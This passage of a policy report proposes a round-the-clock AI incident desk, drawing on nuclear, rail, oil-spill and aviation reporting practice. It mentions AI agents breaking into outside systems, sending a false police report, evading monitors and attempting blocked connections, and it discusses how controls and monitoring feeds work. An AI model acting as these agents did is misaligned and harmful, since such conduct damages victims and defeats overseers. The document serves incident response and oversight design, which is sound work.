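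A permanent line of this kind would suit AI less well. Controllers have something to listen to all day, but if an AI desk received one call every 29 hours, network engineers would be monitoring a line that was almost always silent. Developers would also be reluctant to describe a break-in while their competitors listened, and an intruder who had taken over one participant's telephone system could hear the others planning their defence.

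The desk could instead open a conference call when an event reaches level 1, its highest level of urgency, and phone each responder to bring them into the call. The affected organisation, the cloud company and the developer would hear the same account, and the officer would know who was present. Someone should announce each new participant by name, record the call, and make sure nobody shares passwords on it. The desk should also rehearse this, because starting a conference call with strangers in the middle of the night takes longer than people expect.

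### East Palestine, 2023

When a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, at 8:54 p.m. on 3 February 2023, the company had the information that responders needed but no reliable way of handing it over. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), 38 cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three of those tank cars broke open and fed a fire.

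The firefighters needed to know what was burning, but the fire had destroyed some of the placards that identify the contents of tank cars. The train's crew had a full cargo list, but they had uncoupled the locomotives and driven about a mile from the wreck, where they stayed in the cab until told otherwise, as their training required. Norfolk Southern sent the same information to its own contractor within minutes. Responders learned what the train was carrying only after about an hour, according to NewsNation's *Key details traveled slowly during Ohio derailment response*. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at a hearing that firefighters should not have to drive a mile to find a train crew during an emergency.

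Norfolk Southern called the Response Center at 10:53 p.m., almost two hours after the derailment. NTSB rules require railways to call at the earliest practicable time, and within two hours at most, when a damaged tank car releases hazardous material. The company met that limit by a minute or so, which may be a coincidence. Spill law separately requires the person in charge to report a hazardous release immediately.

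The relay seems to have worked quickly, although the federal accounts list who arrived that night, not whom the watch officer telephoned. Dollhopf (2023), the EPA's on-scene coordinator, writes in *Enforcement Action Memorandum* that the agency mobilised at about 11:30 p.m., 37 minutes after the report. A government timeline published by Punchbowl News shows EPA and Department of Transportation staff reaching the village from 1 a.m., and EPA's *East Palestine, Ohio Train Derailment* puts the agency's arrival no later than 2 a.m. FEMA contacted Ohio's emergency managers at seven.

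If the company had called at nine o'clock, federal specialists might have reached the village two hours sooner. But the Response Center couldn't have solved the firefighters' first problem, finding out what the train carried, because they had probably known for nearly an hour by the time the company called at 10:53. A notification centre that hears from the company late can't make up for a lack of direct contact between the company and the people at the scene. Nuclear plants have that contact because the rules require them to warn local authorities directly.

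People downstream waited longer. Polluted runoff had reached a nearby stream by 4 February, but Dollhopf dates the warning to drinking-water intakes to 5 February. The stream leads to the Ohio River, which supplies drinking water to more than five million people, and monitors later detected one of the train's chemicals at 14 places along the river. The officer taking a report like this needs to ask where the water goes as well as what is in it, and someone has to be responsible for calling the next intake downstream.

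The last failure was that expert advice did not reach the fire chief in command of the scene. On 6 February responders feared that a tank car of vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastics, was about to explode. Norfolk Southern told the chief that all five vinyl chloride cars had to be drained and the chemical burned. The chief agreed, in coordination with Ohio's governor, and the burn sent a huge black cloud over the village. The NTSB later concluded that the burn had been unnecessary. Specialists from Oxy Vinyls, which made the chemical, had doubted that the feared reaction was happening, but Norfolk Southern did not tell the chief. NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* lists the lack of accurate, timely and complete information for local commanders among the accident's main safety issues.

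In June 2024 the federal government required railways to keep electronic cargo lists and give them to responders. Norfolk Southern (2026) says the NTSB concluded in January 2026 that the company had fulfilled every new recommendation in the accident report.

### Borrowing the maker's experts

Since 1971, chemical companies have been able to get expert advice to fire crews through CHEMTREC, the Chemical Transportation Emergency Center. The industry pays for this 24-hour telephone line, and its trade association, the American Chemistry Council, runs it. The line exists partly because US law requires the papers that travel with most hazardous cargoes to show a telephone number that somebody will answer for as long as the cargo is in transit. Whoever answers must know the material and how to deal with an accident involving it, or be able to immediately reach someone who does. A small manufacturer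 can't staff such a line at night, so it registers with CHEMTREC and prints CHEMTREC's number instead.

Suppose a lorry has overturned and is leaking. A fire captain rings CHEMTREC and reads out the product name or the four-digit code on the placard. The specialist who answers has the manufacturer's safety sheet and can say whether water will make things worse and how far back to keep people. If needed, the specialist can add a chemist from the manufacturer to the call. The captain pays nothing. The carrier must still report the spill to the Response Center, because CHEMTREC gives advice and is not part of the government.

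AI developers could lend their engineers to responders in the same way. A hospital that has found an agent on its network needs answers that only the developer's records can give:

- Which accounts and network addresses has the agent used?
- Which of the changes in the hospital's logs did the agent make?
- Has it set up anything that will run later?
- Will it do anything damaging if the hospital cuts it off halfway through a task?

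Large developers can each keep an engineer on call, but a start-up with ten employees can't. Small companies should therefore be able to pay into a shared line, as small chemical manufacturers do. The line would need copies of each company's technical documents and a way to reach that company's staff. The watch officer would connect the call, so the hospital would not need to know about the line.

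An agent carries no placard, so the hospital may not know whose model it is dealing with. Developers could make their agents label their internet requests with a code for the developer and the session. This would help in accidents, where nobody has tried to hide anything. But an attacker could remove the label, so a missing label would prove nothing.

East Palestine suggests that responders need independent advice as well as the company's. The fire chief there depended on the railway for technical advice, and the railway had its own view of what to do. A developer's engineer is in a similar position, because the employer may want to keep a service running or avoid an embarrassing disclosure. Responders should hear the engineer directly, with one of the desk's own duty specialists on the same call, and the officer should ask each separately whether they disagree with the advice. If a different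 company is using the model, it should be on the call too.

### Who can act on an AI incident

Who the watch officer should call first depends on what the agent or its user is doing. In the table below, the first calls go to those who can limit the harm soonest. The officer skips anyone who has already reported the incident.

| Event | Telephone first | Telephone next |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is active on an outside organisation's systems | The organisation; the developer, if known | The cloud host; CISA |
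| An agent endangers a hospital, power supply or water supply | The operator of the service; the developer, if known | The cloud host; the sector's coordinator; local emergency services |
| Someone is running stolen model weights | The owner of the server they are on | The developer; the police |
| An attacker is using an openly released model | The target | The cloud host or internet provider; CISA; the police |
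| A model has given someone serious help toward a biological weapon | The police; the developer, to block the account and keep its records | The health authority |
| An agent has sent a false emergency report | The police force or other service that received it | The developer |

A cloud host, a company that rents out computers over the internet, can suspend a customer's machine within minutes. It can do this without knowing whose model is involved, which is useful when the agent's origin is unknown. But one machine may run services for many people, so the host needs the exact server and time, not just a customer's name.

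CISA is useful mainly when an agent may have reached several organisations. Its watch officer, who is already on the federal list for nuclear emergencies, could alert other likely targets while the AI desk concentrates on the first. If an agent has entered forty companies, the desk could phone those in greatest danger and ask CISA, the sector coordinators and the developer to divide up the rest, with one of them responsible for each company.

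Health authorities have little to do in the first hour of most AI incidents. In the biological case, they can alert laboratories and hospitals to look for unusual illness and check supplies of treatments, but the police come first because they can find the person and search for materials. A user who asks alarming questions may be a student or a novelist, so the centre's officer should pass on the developer's evidence without calling the user a terrorist.

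Some responders will be abroad. Each country that has joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must keep a contact point available around the clock, partly so that other countries can ask it to preserve computer data before someone deletes it. A US desk could reach these contacts through the Department of Justice. That route is good for saving evidence on a foreign server, but calling the host's security staff will usually stop an agent sooner.

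### What each link needs

The desk needs to know that someone will answer, that this person can act, and how long to wait before trying somebody else. Each link therefore needs a named duty contact with authority to act, a tested phone number and an agreed response time.

The contact should be a post that is always staffed, given with the name of the person on duty, as with the regional duty officers in the Hope Creek notice. In one 2026 AI incident involving Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, the notice went to a general inbox. Numbers go out of date when people change jobs or companies change telephone systems, so an officer should ring every registered contact once a month at an unannounced hour, as plants do with the state and county lines, and keep a second number for each.

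Of these requirements, companies are most likely to overlook authority. An engineer may answer in two minutes but then need an hour to find a vice-president who can approve action. Each developer should put in writing that the engineer on call may stop an agent, or withdraw a model from service if necessary, and that nobody will punish an honest mistake. Hospitals need a different rule, because disconnecting the wrong machine can harm patients. They could list in advance which systems night staff may take offline on their own and which need a doctor's agreement.

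Norfolk Southern's warning desk shows why response times matter. On the night of the derailment, a trackside detector that measures the temperature of passing wheel bearings sent an alert about the failing bearing at 8:13 p.m., 41 minutes before the accident. The alert went to a single analyst, who was working from home and watching alerts from the company's entire network. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the analyst was dealing with three more urgent alerts on other trains and didn't notice it. The company's procedures set no time limit for handling such an alert and didn't pass it to anyone else if the analyst failed to respond. They also didn't require the crew to stop and inspect the train, so a prompt reply might have changed nothing. The crew heard an alarm about a minute before the train derailed.

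An AI desk should agree in advance how long to try one contact before moving to the next. The times in this table are proposals. Each is the time allowed for getting a person with the stated authority on the line, and a voicemail or an automatic reply doesn't count.

| Responder | Duty contact | Authority to settle in advance | Answers within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Incident engineer on call | Stop an agent or model without an executive's approval | 5 minutes |
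| Cloud host | Security duty manager | Suspend a customer's machine and keep a copy of its contents | 10 minutes |
| Organisation under attack | Security duty officer or, if unregistered, whoever runs its computers | Take listed machines offline | 10 minutes, if registered |
| CISA | Central watch officer | Warn other organisations without waiting for the victim's consent | 5 minutes |
| Police | Control room of the force concerned | Send officers, or recall them after a false report | At once |
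| Health authority | Duty medical officer | Alert laboratories and hospitals on unconfirmed information | 30 minutes |

If nobody answers in time, the officer calls the deputy and, at the same time, the next responder in the row for that event. At Three Mile Island, the answering service tried both the duty officer and the region's deputy director at home, but both were already on their way to work, so a second number doesn't guarantee an answer. But if the officer calls the cloud host while the developer's deputy is still getting ready to act, an unanswered call delays the response by minutes instead of hours.

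Every call should end with the recipient repeating the main facts and stating what they will do and by when. The officer records the recipient's name and the time. This takes about a minute. In 1979, asking Bethesda to repeat where the crew took the helicopter reading would have caught the confusion over it. Companies will need contracts or a law behind some of these commitments, especially a host's right to suspend a paying customer. The desk's power to pass on names depends on the legal authority of the body that runs it.

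### When the developer can't help

Developers may object that only they can stop a model, so a desk should call them and leave hospitals and cloud companies alone until the facts are clear. This is largely right for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers, because one engineer can halt it everywhere, while a hospital that disconnects protects only itself. The table therefore gives developers a short response time.

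But stopping the model doesn't undo what it has done. Passwords the agent copied still work until the organisation under attack changes them, and a program the agent left behind may keep running. The organisation can disconnect the affected machines without waiting for the developer, and only it knows which machines it can safely do without. It can also warn suppliers and customers whose systems connect to its own, many of whom the developer has never heard of.

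The organisation also holds evidence that can be lost quickly. Computers overwrite old logs, and a technician who wipes an infected machine may destroy the only record of what the agent did there. Rail investigators similarly lost footage after the East Palestine derailment. Twelve days after the accident, the NTSB asked for locomotive video covering the train's passage over the last four detectors, but Norfolk Southern had put the locomotives back into service and new recordings had replaced it. The watch officer should therefore ask the organisation to disconnect a machine from the network but leave it switched on where possible, because some traces disappear when the power goes off. The officer should also ask the organisation to copy the machine's logs before anyone repairs it.

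Calling only the developer also fails when nobody knows which developer to call. A hospital may have only a network address and a time. The officer can send both to every registered developer and cloud host and ask whether the traffic came from one of their systems. Each company can search its own records without learning which hospital is affected. If nobody finds a match within the hour, the officer should assume that no developer can stop the agent, and should concentrate on the target and the host.

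This is the normal situation for openly released models. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies that other people run, and there is no user account to cancel. Its engineers may still be able to explain how the model tends to behave or how to recognise it, so they are still worth calling, but not first. If the copy is running on a rented machine, the cloud host can suspend that machine. If the attacker owns the machine, the internet provider may be able to disconnect it, and the police can look for the attacker. Until one of them succeeds, the target itself has to block the agent and expect it to return from another address.

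## Following the event to its end and checking the system

The first call usually comes while an event is still unfolding, and the people who acted on it need to hear what happens next. For reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations makes the plant responsible for these updates. During the event, staff must immediately report if conditions get worse, or if the emergency changes class or ends. They must also report the results of any assessment and how well their countermeasures are working, and keep a line open throughout if the Operations Center asks.

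The plant must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Few people volunteer this, because admitting that they can't make sense of the instruments can sound like incompetence. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve made the water level in one part of the cooling system rise while the pressure fell, and the operators trusted the level. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, with similarly contradictory readings. An engineer elsewhere might have recognised the pattern if someone had described it early enough.

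AI developers should have the same duties. Their engineers should ring the desk again at once if the agent turns up on another system, a command to stop it fails, or it reached more organisations than they first reported. They should also call about anything they can't explain, such as an account that logs in an hour after they halted the agent using it. The nuclear agency expects the person on the telephone to understand the event, but the call must not interfere with running the plant. A developer likewise needs two people available at night, one to stop the agent and another to talk to the desk.

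### Readings straight from the plant

Callers report only what they have noticed. The Emergency Response Data System, which plants switch on for an alert or anything worse, fills some of the gaps by copying selected readings from the plant's computer to the Operations Center. Plants may also use it in drills. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50*, which estimates the paperwork that the reactor rules create, plants must send new readings every 15 to 60 seconds, test the link each quarter, and give 30 days' notice of computer equipment changes that could disrupt it.

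In an emergency, the agency's main task is to check that the plant gives local officials sound advice about protecting people. Its training manual names four kinds of data that staff need for this, and each has a fairly close counterpart for an AI agent:

| What the desk needs to know | Plant readings | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the hazard itself | Pressure, water level and power in the reactor | How many copies of the agent are running, and whether the stop command worked |
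| Whether the barriers are holding | Pressure, temperature and hydrogen in the containment building | Whether the monitors, network filters and permission limits still work |
| What is getting out | Radiation release rates | Connections and volumes of data going to outside addresses |
| Who may be hit next | Wind speed and direction | Which other systems the agent's remaining passwords can open |

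A feed like this could consist almost entirely of counts, addresses and on-or-off signals, with no customers' text or model output. It would have to come from systems that have accurate clocks and that the agent can't alter. In Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a fully connected log can still be useless in an incident if its data arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps.

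Developers would have reasons to resist the feed. A competitor could infer what a company is training from the number of agents running and the traffic between them. Lawyers would worry about giving the government a minute-by-minute record it could use in court. Some would call the feed redundant, as the nuclear industry's petition did with non-emergency reports, but an AI desk, unlike the nuclear regulator, would have no resident inspectors to rely on instead.

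Security is harder to answer. A desk that collected live data from every large developer would be a tempting target, and a badly built link could give an intruder a way into a developer's network. The nuclear arrangement limits the damage because the plant sends only a small set of readings and activates the link itself. An AI feed could copy this, run on equipment that only transmits, and start only at level 1. The desk could delete the data after a month unless an investigator needs them. Setting up the feed would still take time, since AI developers have no standard facility to measure. Most reactors are variations on two basic designs, yet plants had until October 1991 to submit their plans for installing the system the agency approved in 1985.

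The feed also can't replace automatic controls. Participants at a May 2026 workshop, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An agent may open hundreds more connections before an officer reads the first alert.

### Keeping the evidence

After an aircraft operator calls the NTSB, the operator's main duty is to protect evidence. Under 49 CFR 830.10, it must preserve the wreckage, cargo, recordings and maintenance records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to free people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it should first record where it lay.

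The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports and statements to be filed* requires the operator to submit a written report within ten days of an accident, or once an overdue aircraft has been missing for seven days. Each crew member attaches a statement of the facts as they appeared to him, or sends it later if he is too badly hurt to write. For lesser incidents that required a telephone call, the operator writes a report only if the board asks for one.

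Nuclear plants get 60 days because their report has to identify root causes and corrective action. The agency's inspectors at the plant examine every such report and formally close it in their own quarterly reports. An AI desk could ask for a report of the facts within ten days and another explaining the cause within sixty. Each engineer who was on shift should write a separate statement for the first report, before the company has agreed on an official version.

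US guidance now covers much of what a developer should keep. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October document that defined control incidents, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices. It recommends that, before anything goes wrong, developers decide how to score an incident's severity, run drills, open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and build mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent.

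Once an incident has begun, developers should automatically shut down the agent's activity and pause similar agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies also ask them to preserve, as far as an investigation requires:

- the model's weights, including intermediate versions saved during training;
- the environment in which the agent was working, with its network logs;
- tamper-resistant, time-stamped records of the agent's actions and written reasoning;
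- the actions and tool calls that the controls rejected.

Rejected actions are easy to overlook because nothing came of them, but if the controls blocked thirty attempts to reach outside addresses before one got through, investigators will interpret the successful connection very differently from a single stray request. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI models can behave differently in similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If the model's weights and environment were saved, investigators can repeat the task a few hundred times and count how often the agent misbehaves.

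The agencies want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them. Before restarting, the developer should rebuild its systems from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. It should then record who decided to restart and what risk remained, and write an after-action report.

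The phrase about what the investigation requires is weak because the developer decides what that is, whereas an airline doesn't choose which pieces of wreckage matter. When an AI desk issues an event number, it should also send a preservation notice listing what the company must keep, and only the desk or an investigator should be able to lift it. The affected organisation should receive a notice too, because its logs are evidence that the agent didn't write, as an executive at the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

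A frank after-action report can also hurt the company that writes it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the details most useful for preventing the next incident could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review therefore advise companies to have counsel direct these reports where appropriate, to keep them legally privileged. Companies that follow this advice may never show the desk the document it most needs. US aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the NTSB's own accident report as evidence in suits for damages, though courts can still consider the underlying facts.

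The desk should close an event only when the affected organisations have confirmed that they are no longer exposed and someone outside the responsible team has checked the logs. If either step is impossible, the officer should record that in the file so that readers can tell unresolved events from resolved ones.

### Published logs and withdrawn calls

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Reports* page links to notices by year back to 1999 and offers the latest month as a raw data file. It gives no yearly totals, but the notice numbers allow a rough estimate. In a list kept by TRTR, the organisation of US research reactors, notice 55113 is dated 25 February 2021 and notice 55129, 9 March. An increase of sixteen in about two weeks suggests several hundred notices a year, compared with the 20,000 to 30,000 reports that reach the Response Center.

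Staff at a Texas A&M University research reactor filed Notice 55129 because they believed they had exceeded the reactor's licensed power, but they later withdrew the notice. The same list includes a report from a week earlier, which was not withdrawn, that a fuel element at a government research reactor was damaged when the reactor exceeded a safety limit. There seems to be no published figure for the share of notices that plants withdraw, but anyone could count them because the agency leaves withdrawn notices online.

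The agency estimates that withdrawals take 94 respondents 376 hours a year, or four hours each, and that making a notification takes 5.75 hours, including the work around the call. At its standard rate of $300 an hour, a notification costs $1,725 and a withdrawal $1,200. These are planning assumptions, but they help explain why plants can afford to call early.

Suppose a shift sees something that has a probability *p* of turning out to be reportable. Calling costs *C*, withdrawing costs *W*, and calling late costs *L* in fines, legal fees and lost trust. Calling now costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. If the shift waits for the engineers, it calls only when it has to, but always late, at an average cost of *p*(*C* + *L*). Calling now is cheaper if:

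*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > (*C* + *W*) ÷ *L*

If a late call costs $100,000 (an invented figure), a plant should telephone whenever it thinks an event has at least a 3% chance of being reportable. If lawyers had to clear every withdrawal, at $50,000 each, the threshold would rise to about 34%. The company would then save money by staying silent about an event with a one-in-four chance of being reportable. Nobody does this calculation during a night shift, but a shift manager who has seen colleagues spend weeks justifying a mistaken call will behave much as if he had.

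Longer deadlines would also reduce mistaken calls, since plants would have more time to check. In its regulatory analysis, the agency concluded that the savings would be marginal. An AI desk therefore has little reason to give developers an extra day just to avoid withdrawals.

The Response Center's public logs can mislead readers because they list unchecked calls. One spill can appear several times, under the wrong company, or with a first figure that somebody later corrected. In 2010 the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coast Guard Spill-Response Database Offers Near-Real-Time Story Leads* recommended the database to reporters as a source of stories. It added that an entry might not identify the suspected polluter but might name local police and fire agencies who could say more. Checking entries with those agencies is the right way to use the database. Two years earlier, the society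 had complained that the Coast Guard was delaying reports to censor them, but by 2010 the entries were less than a day old.

A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents to report than one that hardly looks, so AI logs would also mislead anyone who used them to rank companies by number of incidents. Each public entry should therefore show when the event began, when the developer found out and when it called the centre, and should mark any unchecked details as unconfirmed.

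The entry can name the developer, the kind of event, and whether the agent has stopped. Some details should stay out of it:

- the affected organisation's name, until it has secured its systems or agreed to publication;
- any software flaw that the agent exploited and nobody has yet repaired;
- passwords, personal data and dangerous biological or chemical instructions;
- exact instructions for evading a monitor, and long transcripts of an agent doing so.

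The reason for the last restriction is that developers train models on text from the internet, so a detailed public account of how an agent escaped detection could end up in later models' training data. The October guidance addresses a related concern by recommending that developers recover from incidents during training in ways that don't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Other developers and independent researchers still need the transcripts, so the desk should share them under controlled access. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want developers to tell the public what they can as early as feasible. A short entry the next working day, filled in later, would meet both aims.

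### Testing the lines, and penalties for silence

Every morning, usually between four and eight o'clock Eastern time, the watch officer at the Operations Center rings each licensed plant on the dedicated line. The call confirms that the line works, and plant staff voluntarily report the state of the reactor and the electricity grid. The calls take about five minutes a day for each site, based on the 90 hours a year the agency added to its burden estimate when three sites joined the list. Plants also test the line monthly from the control room and from the two centres they open in emergencies.

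An AI desk could ring each large developer in the same way, asking which agents are running with reduced supervision and whether any monitor is out of service. Calling ten developers would take less than an hour. The routine would give the night officer something to do, and a nervous engineer calling about a problem would already know the officer's voice. For smaller companies, the monthly test call would be enough.

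Line checks don't test whether people can do their jobs, so nuclear plants must also hold a full exercise with state and local authorities at least every two years. AI drills could go further by testing discovery. With the agreement of a few senior managers, an examiner could replay a past incident inside a sealed copy of the developer's systems and see whether staff noticed it, stopped the agent and reported it by telephone. An exercise that begins by telling staff what they have found skips discovery, which took Anthropic 72 days in the case of the false police report.

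The desk also has to test its own fallback. It should run one shift a quarter from its backup site, with the normal telephones switched off and the printed contact list in use. Staff will probably find problems, such as a contact list left at the main office.

US penalties for failing to call vary widely. The nuclear agency normally treats a missed or late telephone report as one of its least serious formal violations, with no fine. Failing to report an oil spill immediately is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The same law bars prosecutors from using the notification against the individual who made it, except to prosecute that person for lying.

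A pipeline case in California shows how courts treat late reporting. On 19 May 2015 a Plains All American line burst near Refugio State Beach and spilled more than 100,000 gallons of oil, some of it into the Pacific. Firefighters found oil on the shore around midday. The company called the Response Center at 2:56 p.m., roughly an hour and a half after its staff confirmed the leak. In 2018 a jury convicted Plains of a felony for failing to maintain the pipeline and of eight misdemeanours, including failing to call emergency agencies in time. The court fined it about $3.3 million in all, so it is hard to say how much of the fine was for the delay.

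For AI, a developer that knew of an incident and stayed silent should face a penalty that grows with each hour of delay. A developer that calls on time should face no penalty for the call itself, even if its first account is wrong or it later withdraws the report. These rules would miss a developer that never looks for incidents and so never learns of them. Penalising late discovery fairly would be difficult, but the desk can at least publish how long discovery took.

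### Measuring the desk

Five measures would show whether the desk works. The standards here are proposals, and a new desk should expect to change them after its first year.

| Measure | How to count it | Proposed standard | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | From the first ring to the officer's first question | 95% within 30 seconds | Answering quickly and putting the caller on hold |
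| Time to first relay | From that question until a responder is on the line, at level 1 | Half within 10 minutes | Phoning before asking where the facts came from |
| Contacts reached at first try | Share of first calls that reach somebody with authority to act | 90% | Making test calls only in office hours |
| Reports withdrawn | Share of initial notifications later retracted | No target; ask why if it falls below 5% or exceeds 40% | Discouraging either doubtful calls or withdrawals |
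| Late reports found by others | Events that the desk hears of from a victim, researcher or journalist before the developer calls | As few as possible | Outsiders not looking |

If the share of withdrawn reports falls, developers might be judging events better, but they might equally have started waiting until they are certain before reporting. The measure therefore needs a lower limit.

The desk will handle too few real emergencies to be judged by them. If it reached the right person first time in 24 of 30 urgent events in a year, its observed success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 63% and 90%. Test calls to 50 contacts a month would produce 600 results a year, enough to tell a good contact list from a bad one.

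The last measure is the most informative, because the first four cover only events that somebody reported. Mitiga's executive counts 72 days before Anthropic detected the false police report, 84 days between OpenAI's breach of an Australian government system and its notice to Australia, and about four months before Google confirmed a breach by Gemini. The desk could have answered every call within seconds during those months without shortening these delays. It should therefore measure delay from the start of the event as well as from its discovery.

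The overlap between developers' reports and outsiders' reports can be used to estimate roughly how many events nobody reported. Suppose developers report 40 events in a year, outsiders independently report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers then reported half of the outsiders' cases. If they reported half of all cases, there were 40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80 events, of which the desk heard about 50. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but they probably aren't, since a conspicuous break-in is easier for everyone to notice. The real number of unreported events would then be higher than the estimated 30.

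## Choosing who runs an AI desk, and on what terms

As of December 2026, developers can report AI incidents to several governments, but none of them seems to run a desk that takes these reports around the clock. Some organisation has to host one, and companies will call it promptly only if the legal terms are tolerable.

### Who receives AI reports now

California's Office of Emergency Services must give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and state law exempts developers' reports from public-records requests. The same office runs the California State Warning Center, which answers calls about spills, earthquakes and other emergencies at all hours. The center could easily receive AI reports too, but the statute doesn't require this and the office doesn't seem to have announced it. A developer might therefore meet the deadline by reporting on a Friday evening,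 but nobody would read the report until Monday.

New York and Illinois start receiving reports in January 2027. New York has put its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents since 2017.

In the European Union, reports about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers therefore report to the body that may punish them, as OpenAI found after it reported the Hugging Face attack.

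In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents at once, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so no specific law backs the warning. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the system's purpose as early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to bypass its safeguards).

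The force met six companies on 3 December to discuss the White House accord, the voluntary safety pact of September. According to CNA (2026), they agreed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor at each company by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. CNA's list of what they agreed does not include a place to call. CNA also reports that Michael had spoken of progress on national reporting standards three weeks earlier, but its account gives no telephone number or deadline.

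Other federal channels exist for slower work. Hoefer notes that the October guidance lets developers share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under an executive order on AI security, and it coordinates the repair of software flaws, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A desk could send Gold Eagle the flaw that an agent had exploited, but Gold Eagle is the wrong place to report an agent that is still running.

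Congress has not filled the gap. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would penalize developers who don't submit to NSA review, and an "AI Kill Switch Act" that two House members introduced after the summer's hacks. Its summary mentions no reporting desk. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January.

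### Five possible hosts

Based on the staffing estimates above, an AI desk inside a centre that already works nights would cost about $1.4 million a year. An office with no night shift would have to pay for the second seat as well, bringing the total to about $2.4 million. Neither figure includes supervision or premises.

| Host | Staffed at night now | Strongest on | Power over companies | Weak point in its independence | Yearly cost |
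|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's operations centre | Yes | Networks and break-ins | Mostly advice | Answers to a cabinet department | $1.4 million |
| The Response Center | Yes | Taking calls and finding the right official | None of its own | Few ties to AI companies or AI policy | $1.4 million |
| The US AI standards centre | Apparently not | How models behave | None | Informal reporting to the White House | $2.4 million |
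| A new centre | No | Whatever it hires for | Whatever Congress grants | Depends on the law that creates it | $2.4 million, plus setting up |
| An industry line | Could be, under contract | The developers' own systems | Contracts with its members | Its members pay for it | Members pay |

The choice depends mostly on what callers will report. The worst AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins, and CISA has the most useful skills for the first hour of a break-in. Its watch officers already take cyber reports at all hours and can warn other likely targets. CISA also regulates private companies very little, so callers would not be admitting fault to their regulator.

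But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it was missing from the administration's AI security project in October. It might also treat everything as a hack. A cyber analyst could reasonably decide that a false murder tip to the police is someone else's responsibility, because it isn't an attack on a network.

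The Response Center is less likely to turn away an unusual call, because its officers take calls about everything from diesel to suspicious boats. Since July 2025, Coast Guard rules have also required ships and port facilities to report certain cyber incidents to it. But it has nobody on site who could tell whether a developer's account of its agent makes sense, so it would rely heavily on duty specialists.

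The AI standards centre has the opposite strengths. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities and belongs to the Commerce Department, which recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is running it for now. A night desk would take about a quarter of its budget.

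AP also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, though others think the closer connection might bring the centre more money. If a watch officer at an AI desk needs political approval before telling a hospital that a prominent company's agent is in its records, the call will come too late. The law should therefore give the officer advance permission to warn people in danger, whoever hosts the desk.

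The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, and it has tested US companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. It could not run an American desk, but it could lend one experts during London office hours, nine to five, which in winter are four in the morning to noon in Washington. If Japan's AI safety institute joined, its office hours would cover seven in the evening to three in the morning, Washington time. Together with American office hours, that would mean a specialist on model behaviour was already at work for 21 hours of each weekday. Weekends would still need an on-call rota, and developers would have to agree to let foreign officials hear about their models.

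A new centre would be free of these histories and could have legal powers that none of the others has, but it would spend its first year or two hiring, vetting and training people who had never answered a live call. An industry line could open sooner, but it would have to decide whether to warn victims about the companies that fund it. Industry should instead supply engineers to a public desk that receives the reports.

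The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started its confidential reporting programme in 1975 and moved it to NASA the following year, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. Wei and Heim, who draw on nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries, also discuss how systems differ when a regulator runs them. Choosing who should take urgent calls is harder than choosing who should take confidential reports, because the people who answer must be able to get something done. CISA is the best compromise of the five, provided that the AI officer is based there, the list of reportable events covers more than hacking, and the standards centre and its foreign counterparts supply the specialists. If CISA can't get the staff, the Response Center is the next best host.

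### One call for several duties

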